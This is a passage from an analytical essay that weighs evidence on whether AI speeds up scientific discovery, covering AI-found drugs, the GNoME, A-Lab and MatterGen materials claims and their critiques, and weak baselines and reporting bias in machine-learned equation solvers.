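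Confirmation would be very good news for patients but only weak evidence that AI improves the odds of finding a drug. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI leaves the Phase II success rate at 29%, close to the industry's average, or raises it to 40%. One success is 1.38 times as likely at the higher rate, so it should raise the forecaster's confidence in that rate from 50% to 58%. One failure should lower it from 50% to 46%. The failure of REC-994 is therefore only weak evidence against such an improvement.

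That calculation also assumes that the forecaster picked the drug before seeing its result. If ten drugs enter Phase II and each has a 29% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 97%, so a field with no advantage over the rest of the industry would almost certainly have a success to report. Of the 117 AI-enabled drugs that Haque and colleagues counted, about nine would eventually win approval at the industry's past rate of 7.9%. The first approval will show that AI can contribute to a useful drug, but an approval would be likely even if AI had not improved the odds.

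Drugs that drop out of development tend to get less attention. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) spends several paragraphs on rentosertib and one sentence on VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI. VRG50635 failed to move beyond Phase I, and Bilodeau gives no reason. Recursion cut back its pipeline after the disappointment with REC-994 and a setback with a drug for neurofibromatosis type II, which causes tumours on nerves. Development of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, also stopped after Phase I.

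These programmes ended for different reasons, or for reasons that outsiders don't know, so they don't show how well AI works. Many programmes end this way in ordinary drug development. But anyone who cites rentosertib as a typical AI drug should count these programmes too.

### What the AI contributed

A company can also decide how much credit to give its AI once it knows the result. In both of its announcements about REC-994, Recursion traced the drug to "the earliest version of what would become the foundational technology" of its current system. With that wording, the company could attribute the drug's failure to old tools. That would be fair, but Recursion had counted the same drug as a milestone for the current system when the results looked hopeful. When the programme ended, Chris Gibson, the chief executive, said that the disease REC-994 targeted was the first area the company had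 explored with AI-driven drug discovery.

Bilodeau reports in PharmaVoice that Recursion licensed REC-4881 from the Japanese company Takeda after AI suggested that the drug's mechanism could treat an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps. Recursion has reported a median reduction of 43% in the amount of polyps after three months. If that holds up, AI will have found a valuable use for a drug it did not design, so the result would not be evidence that AI produces safer or better molecules.

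Rentosertib has a stronger claim to the label, because Insilico used AI for both the target and the molecule. The target's novelty is less clear. The company calls TNIK a novel target that others had neglected in lung fibrosis. In *AI Meets IPF*, the drug's developers acknowledge that scientists have long investigated TNIK, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework* calls it well characterised. These descriptions can all be true if researchers knew the protein well but had paid little attention to its role in lung fibrosis, in which case the AI's achievement was to connect it to that disease.

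Cruwys doubts that even this was much of a departure. He told Saintsing that Insilico looked for targets in the same biological pathways and datasets as the rest of the industry and tested its molecule in the same laboratory models. Most drugs from that approach failed in late trials. AI may have helped the company search faster where others had already looked, which would make speed the more important claim.

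### Eighteen months from where to where

Insilico says that its programmes take an average of 12 to 18 months to produce a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company selects for the safety studies required before human trials. It compares this with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional drug discovery. Rentosertib is the usual example. The paper on its discovery, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, puts the time at roughly 18 months. Other accounts measure the time to different endpoints.

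| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery paper | Target discovery | Choice of preclinical candidate | about 18 months |
| Insilico's founder, quoted by Saintsing | Target selection | Safety studies needed for human trials | about 18 months |
| *AI Meets IPF* | Start of project | Clinical testing | 30 months |
| AJMC | Start of target discovery | End of first human trials | 30 months |

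The discovery paper gives the most precise timeline, and Insilico's own dates support it. The company identified TNIK as a target in 2019 and chose the molecule in February 2021. To its credit, Insilico included the search for a target in the timeline, though leaving it out would have made the project look faster.

The comparison is harder to check because Insilico doesn't say in its announcements where the figure of 2.5 to 4 years comes from or whether it also includes the search for a target. If it doesn't, the comparison understates the company's advantage. But Insilico's own average of 12 to 18 months covers only the 22 projects that produced a candidate between 2021 and 2024, so a project it gave up after two years would not affect the average. The company also decides for itself when a molecule is good enough to count as a candidate, and it can shorten its times by deciding sooner.

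Insilico also reported a 100% success rate for these projects in moving candidates into safety studies. This means only that the company began safety studies on every molecule it had picked for them. By July 2026 it had chosen 31 candidates, and 13 of them had received clearance for human trials. Many of the other 18 may still be moving towards clearance, so 13 out of 31 is not a success rate either, but it gives a better idea of how far the pipeline has progressed.

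If Insilico's figures are right, choosing rentosertib took 18 months instead of 30 to 48, which makes that step 1.7 to 2.7 times faster. But the first Phase III patient received a dose about seven years after the company identified the target. If everything after the choice of molecule had taken just as long without AI, a traditional project would have reached the same point in about eight to nine and a half years. The overall speed-up so far would then be between 1.14 and 1.35 times.

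The speedup ratio will shrink further as later steps add time that AI has not cut. If the trial and the regulators' review take another three years, rentosertib will have reached patients 1.10 to 1.25 times as fast as it would have without AI. If the drug works, saving one to two and a half years would still matter a great deal to people with a disease that often kills within four years.

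## Millions of predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

Insilico saved time on an early step, choosing a molecule. Materials science has a similar step, choosing which crystals to try to make. On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. The same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Together, the two announcements suggested that AI could now both invent materials and make them.

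### What "stable" means

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. Before trying to make one, chemists want to know whether the proposed arrangement would last or turn into something else. They usually calculate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, and compare it with the energies of other materials the same atoms could form.

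Suppose the elements A and B form one known compound, AB. Let the pure elements have zero energy and AB have −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. Someone proposes the compound A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB with two atoms of A left over, for an average of −50 meV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −60 meV per atom, its energy is lower than that mixture's, so it counts as stable.

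Then someone else finds A₂B, with an energy of −90. The atoms of A₃B could now form A₂B with one atom of A left over, with an average energy of −67.5. A₃B is therefore no longer stable, although its own energy hasn't changed.

On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the boundary formed by the lowest energies that any compound or mixture can reach. Crystals on the hull count as stable. A crystal above it could lower its energy by breaking down, though this may happen too slowly for anyone to observe. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at room temperature but does not noticeably turn into it.

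Predicted stability is therefore a surrogate endpoint for whether anyone can make a crystal and whether it is useful. It is an imperfect guide even to the first. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, note that many compounds chemists have already made are unstable according to DFT, while some that DFT predicts to be stable are hard to make.

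### From 2.2 million to 736

GNoME is a neural network that estimates the energy of a crystal from its atoms and their neighbours. DeepMind's researchers generated candidate crystals, used the network to discard the unpromising ones and checked the rest with DFT. They then trained the network on the results and repeated the process.

The paper on GNoME, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), reports 2.2 million structures below the convex hull as it stood before the project, when researchers knew of 48,000 stable crystals. In a conference talk, co-author Aykol (2024) describes the 2.2 million as stable relative to the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Most of them are unstable relative to other new crystals on the same list. About 381,000, or 17%, are still stable when the comparison includes all the new crystals.

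Headlines used the larger number. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), gave the stable count in the line below the title. Freethink followed with *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*, and The Next Web with *DeepMind’s AI has found more new materials in a year* (2023).

| Claim | Made by | Count behind it |
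|---|---|---|
| "Millions of new materials" | Merchant and Cubuk | 2.2 million |
| "2.2 million new materials" | Freethink | 2.2 million |
| 45 times as many as in the history of science | The Next Web | 2.2 million, against 48,000 |
| About 800 years' worth of knowledge | Merchant and Cubuk, quoted by Freethink | 2.2 million |
| Ten times as many stable materials | GNoME paper | 381,000, against 48,000 |

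The Next Web's factor of 45 compares crystals that were stable only relative to the older set of competing materials with crystals that were stable relative to all competing materials. Applying the stricter standard to both groups gives a factor of eight.

The 800-year figure also depends on the baseline. According to a copy of the paper's text on Ready Tensor, the number of stable crystals found by other groups grew from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023. At that pace, they would have needed roughly 60 years to find another 381,000, which is still a remarkable gain for one project. Those groups were also using computers, so 60 years is a better starting point than 800 for a forecaster estimating what AI added.

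Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, a summary of the paper, notes that laboratories have made 736 of the predicted crystals. DeepMind says that other scientists made them independently, which is good evidence that GNoME can identify crystals that exist. It is not evidence that GNoME speeds up discovery, because those scientists did not use its list. The figure of 736 out of 381,000 is also not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

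### Novel, credible and useful

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) checked part of the list by hand to see whether the predicted compounds were novel, credible and useful. The two materials chemists, both at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read the first 250 entries in a showcase of about 2,000, then drew ten at random from the full stable list of 384,870 entries.

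Cheetham and Seshadri could match all ten structures to entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that experimenters have reported. Most of GNoME's versions had different elements in a familiar arrangement. But ten is a small sample. By Wilson's method, as few as 72% of the compounds on the list could have known structures, which would leave more than 100,000 that do not. Cheetham and Seshadri had not yet found a strikingly novel compound but expected the list to contain some.

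Their doubts about credibility rest on firmer evidence. In an ordered crystal, each atomic position, or site, belongs to one element. In many real crystals, two or more similar elements share sites at random, which chemists call disorder. Terbium and samarium are so alike that they will almost certainly mix, yet GNoME's list includes a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which each metal has its own sites. If the metals mix, the compound is a variant of a structure that chemists already know.

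The error comes from the calculation. Researchers run DFT on a small repeating block of atoms at absolute zero, so they must put each atom in a definite place, and one arrangement will always have the lowest energy. The heat of a furnace favors random mixing because there are vastly more mixed arrangements than ordered ones, and the calculation leaves this effect out.

Artificial ordering also makes a crystal less symmetric, so its effect is visible across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's stable crystals all lack a centre of symmetry and together cover about a third of the entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre, and it covers 1% of entries there. This comparison uses all 384,870 GNoME entries, so it is much stronger evidence than the sample of ten.

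About 11% of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium, so few manufacturers are likely to use the 6,754 actinium compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, and that GNoME's list therefore contains no new materials. The GNoME paper does suggest some crystals for carrying lithium ions in batteries, but they contain ingredients that tend to break down at battery voltages.

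They also found GNoME's predicted proportions of elements generally believable and its underlying approach sound. In an earlier study of major advances, including lithium-ion batteries, they concluded that most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds chemists already know. By that argument, a much longer list of real compounds would be valuable.

In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind responded, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that others had made, and said that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. This is a fair response to the criticism about structure, since a known structure with different elements can have new properties, but it doesn't address the problem of elements that will not stay on separate sites.

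### Seventeen days in A-Lab

A-Lab seemed to offer the missing test because its robots tried to make predicted compounds. The robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. The scattering produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software uses this pattern to check whether the target has formed and, if not, changes the recipe. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and that human help with the synthesis brought the total to 43.

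Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They looked most closely at the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of these, and many had several.

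| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Predicted pattern a very poor match for the measured one | 18 |
| Structure used in the analysis different from the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

The most common problem, which Cheetham and Seshadri had also found in GNoME's list, is that a compound is predicted to have each metal on its own sites, but the sample shows no sign of that order. For example, the Materials Project predicted an ordered compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, Mg₃NiO₄. The order would add a peak to the X-ray pattern at about 21 degrees, but the pattern from A-Lab's sample has no such peak. The pattern fits an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were close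 relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not regard their analysis as definitive. For some compounds, no analysis of these X-ray patterns could determine whether the crystal was ordered or disordered, because tin, indium and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that both forms give almost the same pattern. A-Lab could have made a new ordered compound in these cases, but claiming a discovery requires ruling out the known disordered one, and the A-Lab team had not done so.

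Robert Palgrave, one of Leeman's co-authors, had raised the same concerns online before Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, responded in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that Ceder presented additional data to support the claim that A-Lab had made the compounds. He also conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray patterns, according to VentureBeat.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* about two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the system that made the predictions, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target because it had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel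 materials".

The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. This is compatible with the finding that A-Lab made nothing new, because the A-Lab team counts a target as made even when some of its elements share sites, whereas Leeman and colleagues would call many of those products known compounds.

A-Lab therefore remains an achievement in automation. Its robots attempted more than three targets a day, and its software usually identified the products correctly, at least by the team's own definition. To show that this was faster than ordinary chemistry, someone would need to know how long skilled chemists would take to attempt the same 57 targets. Many of the products were variants of known compounds, so the chemists might have been able to start from published recipes.

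### A showcase compound from 1971

In January 2025, Microsoft introduced MatterGen, a generative model that proposes crystals to match properties the user specifies. Microsoft contrasts this with screening, in which researchers work through a long list of candidates. As proof that the model worked, its developers had one of the proposed crystals made in a laboratory. The crystal, TaCr₂O₆, is a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and its measured resistance to compression was within 20% of the predicted value.

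In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) compared the published structure with older ones. The laboratory had produced a disordered version in which tantalum and chromium share sites. When rotated a quarter turn, its structure matches that of TaCrO₄, which chemists first reported in 1971. MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of TaCrO₄. The disordered compound was in the collection that the developers used to check whether predictions were new, but the check failed to match it to the prediction.

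The predicted compound, TaCr₂O₆, has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, while the old one, TaCrO₄, has one. However, Juelsholt found that the developers had analysed the X-ray pattern as though the atoms were perfectly still, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated ratio. With realistic vibrations, the estimate was about 1.3 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, closer to the old compound than to the predicted one. Juelsholt cautions that this estimate might also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument in enough detail.

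Chemists disagree about whether a new ratio in a known mixture counts as a new material. A new ratio might count if it gave the material better properties. The measured resistance to compression of MatterGen's material was 169 gigapascals, which is fairly close to what its developers asked for but lower than the 181 gigapascals for the compound from 1971.

One compound can't establish how often MatterGen repeats its training data. Juelsholt found no other previously reported compound among the model's public predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. He did not contact the developers before publishing. The case counts more against the evidence for MatterGen than against the model itself, because the developers made only this compound to show that the model can find new materials. Since the compound was already known, they have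 not yet shown that it can.

### Swapping ions

A much older way for chemists to propose crystals is to take a known one and swap some of its ions (charged atoms) for similar ones, such as strontium for calcium in calcium titanate. The result is often stable because the new ions are about the right size and have the right charge.

Szymanski and Bartel, who had both worked on A-Lab, used this method as a baseline for four generative models, including MatterGen. Their program chose which ions to swap based on how often one replaces the other in known crystals. They also used an even weaker baseline, which put random elements into known structures and kept only combinations whose electric charges balanced. From each method, they took 500 crystals that were not already in the Materials Project and used DFT to calculate how many were on the convex hull.

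In a further test, the researchers screened each method's proposals with CHGNet, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy in seconds. For each method, they then used DFT to check 300 crystals that CHGNet had predicted to be stable.

| Method | Stable | Stable after screening | New type of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping ions | 9.2% | 15.2% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | under 9% | 7.2% |
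| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | under 9% | 8.2% |
| Random elements | 1.4% | 7.6% | 0% |

Without screening, ion swapping produced 46 stable crystals out of 500, about three times as many as the 15 from MatterGen, the best of the generative models. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. But ion swapping also proposed more crystals that were already in the database. Allowing for those, it yielded about 6.7 new stable crystals per 100 proposals, compared with 2.8 for MatterGen.

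MatterGen's developers had reported a much higher rate, about 38%. Szymanski and Bartel attribute most of the difference to how stability was defined. The developers counted any crystal within 100 meV per atom of the hull as stable, while Szymanski and Bartel required it to be on the hull. A looser limit is defensible because chemists make some crystals above the hull, but the chance of making one falls as the distance grows. Szymanski and Bartel also retrained MatterGen on a smaller dataset so that all the models learned from similar data. Training it on more data raised its rate from 3.0% to 5.4%, still well below that of ion swapping.

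Screening changed the ranking, raising FTCP from 2.0% to 22.4%, clearly ahead of ion swapping. CrystaLLM's lead over ion swapping is about five crystals in 300, which could easily be chance. Even random elements reached 7.6% after screening, more than twice MatterGen's unscreened rate. The screening network was built with machine learning, so these results support using AI to filter candidates more than using it to invent them.

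Unlike the baselines, generative models can propose new types of structure. Ion swapping only puts different elements into known structures, whereas about 7% of MatterGen's crystals and 8% of CDVAE's had a type of structure missing from a standard catalogue. The four models together produced only about 90 such crystals, and none was stable. At the models' usual success rates, about two would have been stable on average, and the chance of finding none would have been about one in eight. The test therefore does not show that new types of structure are less likely to be stable than the models' other proposals.

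Most users want a particular property as well as stability. Szymanski and Bartel asked for a band gap of about 3 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron, and it affects how a material handles light and current. FTCP came within half an electronvolt of the target in 61.4% of cases, and ion swapping did so in 37.2%. Only 3.0% of FTCP's crystals were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion swapping. If hitting the target and being stable were unrelated, about 1.8% of FTCP's crystals would do both, compared with 5.7% for ion swapping.

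They then asked for crystals that are extremely hard to compress. Combining elements at random and filtering the results with a neural network worked best, succeeding in 15.4% of cases, compared with 9.2% for FTCP and 8.6% for ion swapping. Few known crystals have this property, so FTCP had few examples to learn from and ion swapping had few good crystals to start with. About 2% of each method's crystals were stable. This test is probably a better guide than the band gap test to whether AI will find exceptional materials, because exceptional materials have few known relatives by definition.

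Szymanski and Bartel did not test GNoME. Since DeepMind says GNoME reuses known structures by design, it may share some of ion swapping's advantage.

### Trying to make them

All of these percentages come from calculations. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted crystals to find out how often they form. They picked compounds of three elements that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays.

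Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal with the right composition, including two in a different arrangement from the one predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight were already known, although the team had tried to exclude known compounds. Three others (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) were entirely new. The remaining two were partly new. Chemists had reported the composition of one but not its structure, and they knew the structure of the other at a different ratio of the same elements.

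Ten of the failures were disordered versions of the predicted crystal, and eleven separated into other compounds. X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of the disordered crystals, so there could have been as many as eleven successes.

Some of the compounds that failed to form by arc melting might form by another route. The compounds also came from general databases, not from GNoME or MatterGen. But AI projects and ordinary calculations both use predicted stability as an endpoint, and the experiment suggests that this endpoint is weak. The databases also disagreed about whether a compound was stable for 14 of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one.

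Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier attempts, including those by Gautier, Narayan, Prein and their colleagues. The success rates range from zero to 94%.

| Team | Compounds attempted | Compounds made |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 from one chemical family | 15, all new |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36, including partly disordered ones |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7, of which 6 were already known |
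| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8, of which 3 were already known |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 sulphides and selenides | 0 |

Gautier and colleagues did best because they were selective. They searched one family of compounds that chemists understand well, themselves calculated the energies of competing phases, and chose targets that were mostly far below the hull. Their result is a strong baseline for claims that an AI system finds new compounds, although the same approach might do worse in a less familiar family.

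Di Gianluca and colleagues found a way to pick better targets from the databases. They kept compounds that were below the hull in one database, that a machine-learning model rated unlikely to be disordered, and whose atoms would settle back into place after a small push. Eleven of the 34 targets passed, including all eight successes. They chose this combination after seeing which compounds had formed, so the success rate of eight in eleven will probably fall on new targets. The disorder model is the part most likely to work on new targets too, because it was trained on other compounds and none of the 14 targets it rated more likely disordered than not formed as predicted.

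### What would count as acceleration

At A-Lab's pace, a laboratory would need about 300 years to try every crystal on GNoME's stable list. It would benefit greatly from having the best candidates ranked first, but not from a longer list. If the filter from the arc-melting experiment works on new targets, a chemist could get eight compounds from 11 attempts instead of 34. That would make this stage about three times as productive, a substantial gain from AI.

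Other researchers also think the difficulty comes after prediction. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that scarce data and the complexity of synthesis hold the field back, and that researchers need to combine AI with chemical insight. *From prediction to realization*, a review, contrasts the millions of structures that AI had predicted to be stable with the several hundred that laboratories had made. Helix (2026) describes an international project that produced two new crystals after applying machine learning in 2025 to compounds of oxygen with two other elements.

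Making a compound is only an early step toward using it. Three of the 34 compounds in the arc-melting experiment came from a search for superconductors, which carry current without resistance. Only one of the three formed, and chemists had already reported it. The researchers who made MatterGen's compound also measured the property they had asked for, but the older compound was better.

A fair test of whether AI does this work better would give two teams the same budget and the same goal, such as a solid that carries lithium ions and survives in a battery. One team would use a generative model, and the other would use ion swapping with the same neural network as a filter. Independent crystallographers would check what each team had made and whether it was new. The score would be the number of compounds that outperform the best existing one, with every failed attempt counted.

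To find out whether the whole field was moving faster, researchers would need to compare how long similar companies with and without AI take to get a new material into use. The best-known attempt at such a comparison, an MIT study of a materials laboratory, has been withdrawn. Without it, the bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate. If choosing candidates takes up a tenth of a 15-year project, and making, testing and scaling up the material take the rest, then an AI that chose perfectly and instantly would save 18 months, an overall speed-up of 1.11. It would save more time if better candidates also led to fewer failures later, which is why the share of predicted materials that can be made matters more than the number of predictions.

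## Speed-ups over older software: equation solvers and chip layout

Researchers have repeated some of the best-known comparisons between AI and older software, for programs that solve equations and for one that lays out computer chips, and often got very different results. Checking a speed-up should be much easier than testing a predicted crystal, because anyone who has both programs can time them on the same problem, whereas the crystal has to be made.

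### Accuracy costs time

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity, such as pressure or temperature, changes across space and time. Engineers and physicists use them to model things like the air around a wing or the plasma in a fusion reactor. Most of these equations have no exact formula for the solution, so people approximate it with a program called a solver. A solver typically divides space into a grid of cells and time into short steps, and at each step it calculates how neighbouring cells affect each other.

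A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. In a two-dimensional flow, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells, and many solvers must also halve their time steps to keep the calculation stable. The work therefore increases about eightfold. Such a solver does about 512 times as much work on a 256 by 256 grid as on a 32 by 32 grid.

A learned solver is usually a neural network that trains on many answers from a standard solver and then predicts the answer to a new problem. It can be far faster, but its answers are usually less accurate. Developers often time it against the fine-grid solver that produced the training data. This comparison can overstate the learned solver's advantage, because the standard solver could also run 512 times faster on a coarser grid, with some loss of accuracy.

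McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, propose two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the programs at equal accuracy or equal running time. This usually means coarsening the standard solver's grid until its errors are as large as the network's. The second is to compare the network with an efficient standard method for the equation. A good method can be hundreds of times faster than a poor one, and even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest on a given problem.

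### Sixty weak baselines out of 76

McGreivy and Hakim, who worked at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, then checked how often researchers followed these rules. They looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared the solver's speed with that of a standard method, and found 82. The learned solver was faster in 76 of them, slower in four, and had similar or mixed results in two. For each of the 76, they took the main claim, usually the speed-up in the abstract, and checked the comparison behind it.

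Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule and so had a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. In 25 of the 60, the standard method was inefficient. The other 35 broke only the first rule, which developers can follow without being experts in numerical methods.

The most impressive claims had the weakest support. Nine of the ten most-cited articles used a weak baseline. Speed-ups among the 60 went as high as a million, while the largest that any of the 14 fair articles gave as its main result was four to five times. (Several of the 14 reported greater accuracy or fewer steps instead of a speed-up.)

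These grades are the judgements of two people. When they were unsure whether an article had followed a rule, they assumed it had. They also emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies covering 23 articles. Seven replies agreed with the grades, six disagreed and two added information, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six grades as a result. The review covers only equations related to fluids, so 79% is not an estimate for AI in science as a whole.

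They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. The standard method then beat the learned solver in seven of them. The table shows five of the ten comparisons.

| Learned solver | Original claim | Problem with the baseline | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to 1,000 times faster | More accurate than the network | 7 times faster |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 1,000 times faster | More accurate than the network | About 10 times slower |
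| Lu and colleagues | Substantially lower computing cost | More accurate than the network | About 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues | 40 to 80 times faster | Inefficient method | Slightly slower |
| Bar-Sinai and colleagues | Works on a grid 4 to 8 times coarser | Inefficient method | Needs 2 to 4 times fewer values |

The first row concerns the Fourier neural operator, the subject of the most-cited article in the review. Its developers reported that it solved a problem in 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a standard solver on a 256 by 256 grid. But the network's answers were less accurate. McGreivy and Hakim used a standard method that describes how the flow varies inside each cell, instead of giving each cell a single value. This method was about as accurate as the network on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which reduced the network's speed advantage to a factor of seven.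 Even that figure may overstate the advantage, because the network ran on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip well suited to neural networks, while the standard solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

Kochkov and colleagues followed the first rule, and McGreivy and Hakim praise their graph of computing time against accuracy as an example for others. The Kochkov team's only mistake was its choice of standard method. The team later repeated the test with a better standard method, which ran faster than a similar learned solver.

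Even a fair speed-up leaves out the cost of generating the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for the number of problems, N, that a learned solver must solve before it has saved any time:

data time + training time + N × t/s = N × t

Here t is the time the standard solver needs to solve one problem as accurately as the network, and s is the speed-up. Suppose preparing the data and training the network take 100 hours in total. If the standard solver needs 2.2 seconds per problem and the network 0.005, the network saves time overall after about 164,000 problems. If a better standard solver needs only 0.035 seconds, seven times as long as the network, the number rises to 12 million. A company that tests millions of designs might solve that many problems, but a physicist who needs fifty simulations will not.

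### Failures that stayed in the drawer

Weak baselines make published improvements look larger, and unreported failures make them look more common. McGreivy and Hakim read 232 abstracts that reported results in this area. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

They also looked at physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). Most learned solvers are trained to reproduce a standard solver's answers, but a PINN is trained until its output nearly satisfies the equation itself. Specialists know that PINNs are much slower than standard solvers on ordinary problems. Yet in a sample of 60 articles that used PINNs on such problems, only five (8%) mentioned the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver.

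The gap between 8% and 80% exaggerates the bias, because articles had to compare speeds to be included in the 76 but not in the 60. Better evidence is that only seven of the 60 mentioned relative speed anywhere in the text. In all 60, the researchers had run a standard solver to check the PINN's accuracy, so they must have had a good idea of how long the solver took. McGreivy and Hakim describe all this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

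In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy admits to contributing to the problem. In 2019, as a doctoral student, he tried to use a PINN on the equations of plasma physics. He first replaced an example from the original PINN paper with another very simple equation, and the result looked nothing like the exact solution. It looked right after a lot of tuning, but no amount of tuning worked on slightly harder equations.

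A friend at another university told McGreivy about similar failures. The inventors of PINNs had also noticed that settings that worked well for one equation could fail for another, but their paper showed no examples of failure. McGreivy presented his own failures only on a poster at an obscure conference. He says it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost a thousand citations, and the original PINN paper has 14,000.

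McGreivy was a beginner, so some of the trouble may have been his own fault. But the interest in the later paper suggests that many others had the same experience, and before that paper came out they had little way of finding out about one another.

### Leaked answers and hidden tests

A comparison can also go wrong because the new method looks better than it is. One cause is data leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data. Suppose researchers train an AI to spot a disease on X-rays, and some patients have one X-ray in the training set and another in the test set. The AI can then score well by recognising those patients, but it will do worse in a hospital where every patient is new.

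The problem extends far beyond equation solvers. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compiled 22 reviews from 17 fields that had examined leakage in 294 papers. By the time of McGreivy's article, their list of papers with leakage had grown to 648 in 30 fields. These are counts of known cases without a denominator, so we can't use them to work out what share of papers have leakage. The counts also rise when more people look for it.

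One remedy is a shared test whose answers the developers cannot see. In CASP, a competition held every two years, entrants predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Entrants can't train on the answers, and they can't pick a flattering test because the organisers choose the proteins and score every entry the same way. DeepMind used CASP to demonstrate the accuracy of AlphaFold, which is widely seen as AI's greatest success in science.

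McGreivy and Hakim want funding agencies to set similar challenges for equation solvers. They suggest problems that standard methods cannot solve, or can solve only with great effort, so that researchers cannot choose a weak baseline. For ordinary problems, hiding the answers would not be enough, because the problem in the 60 articles was mostly the baseline. Experts in standard methods would also have to enter their own best programs, and the organisers would have to time every program at the same accuracy.

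Weather forecasting comes close to this arrangement. Nobody can train a model on tomorrow's weather, so live forecasts are a hidden test, and the physics-based models that weather services have refined for decades are a strong baseline. McGreivy, despite his scepticism, lists weather among AI's real successes. AI forecasts have been up to 20% more accurate than physics-based ones, though less detailed. The 20% figure is the best result, so the typical gain is presumably smaller.

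AI probably does better here because it can improve accuracy as well as speed. A network that learns from a standard solver's answers can at best match them, whereas a weather model learns from records that draw on real observations, so it can avoid some of the errors in physics-based models. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google had independently reached conclusions similar to McGreivy's about equation solvers, moved on to weather and climate because AI showed this kind of promise there. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, argues that AI may also do better on complex industrial problems than on the simpler ones in the review.

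### Google's six-hour chip layouts

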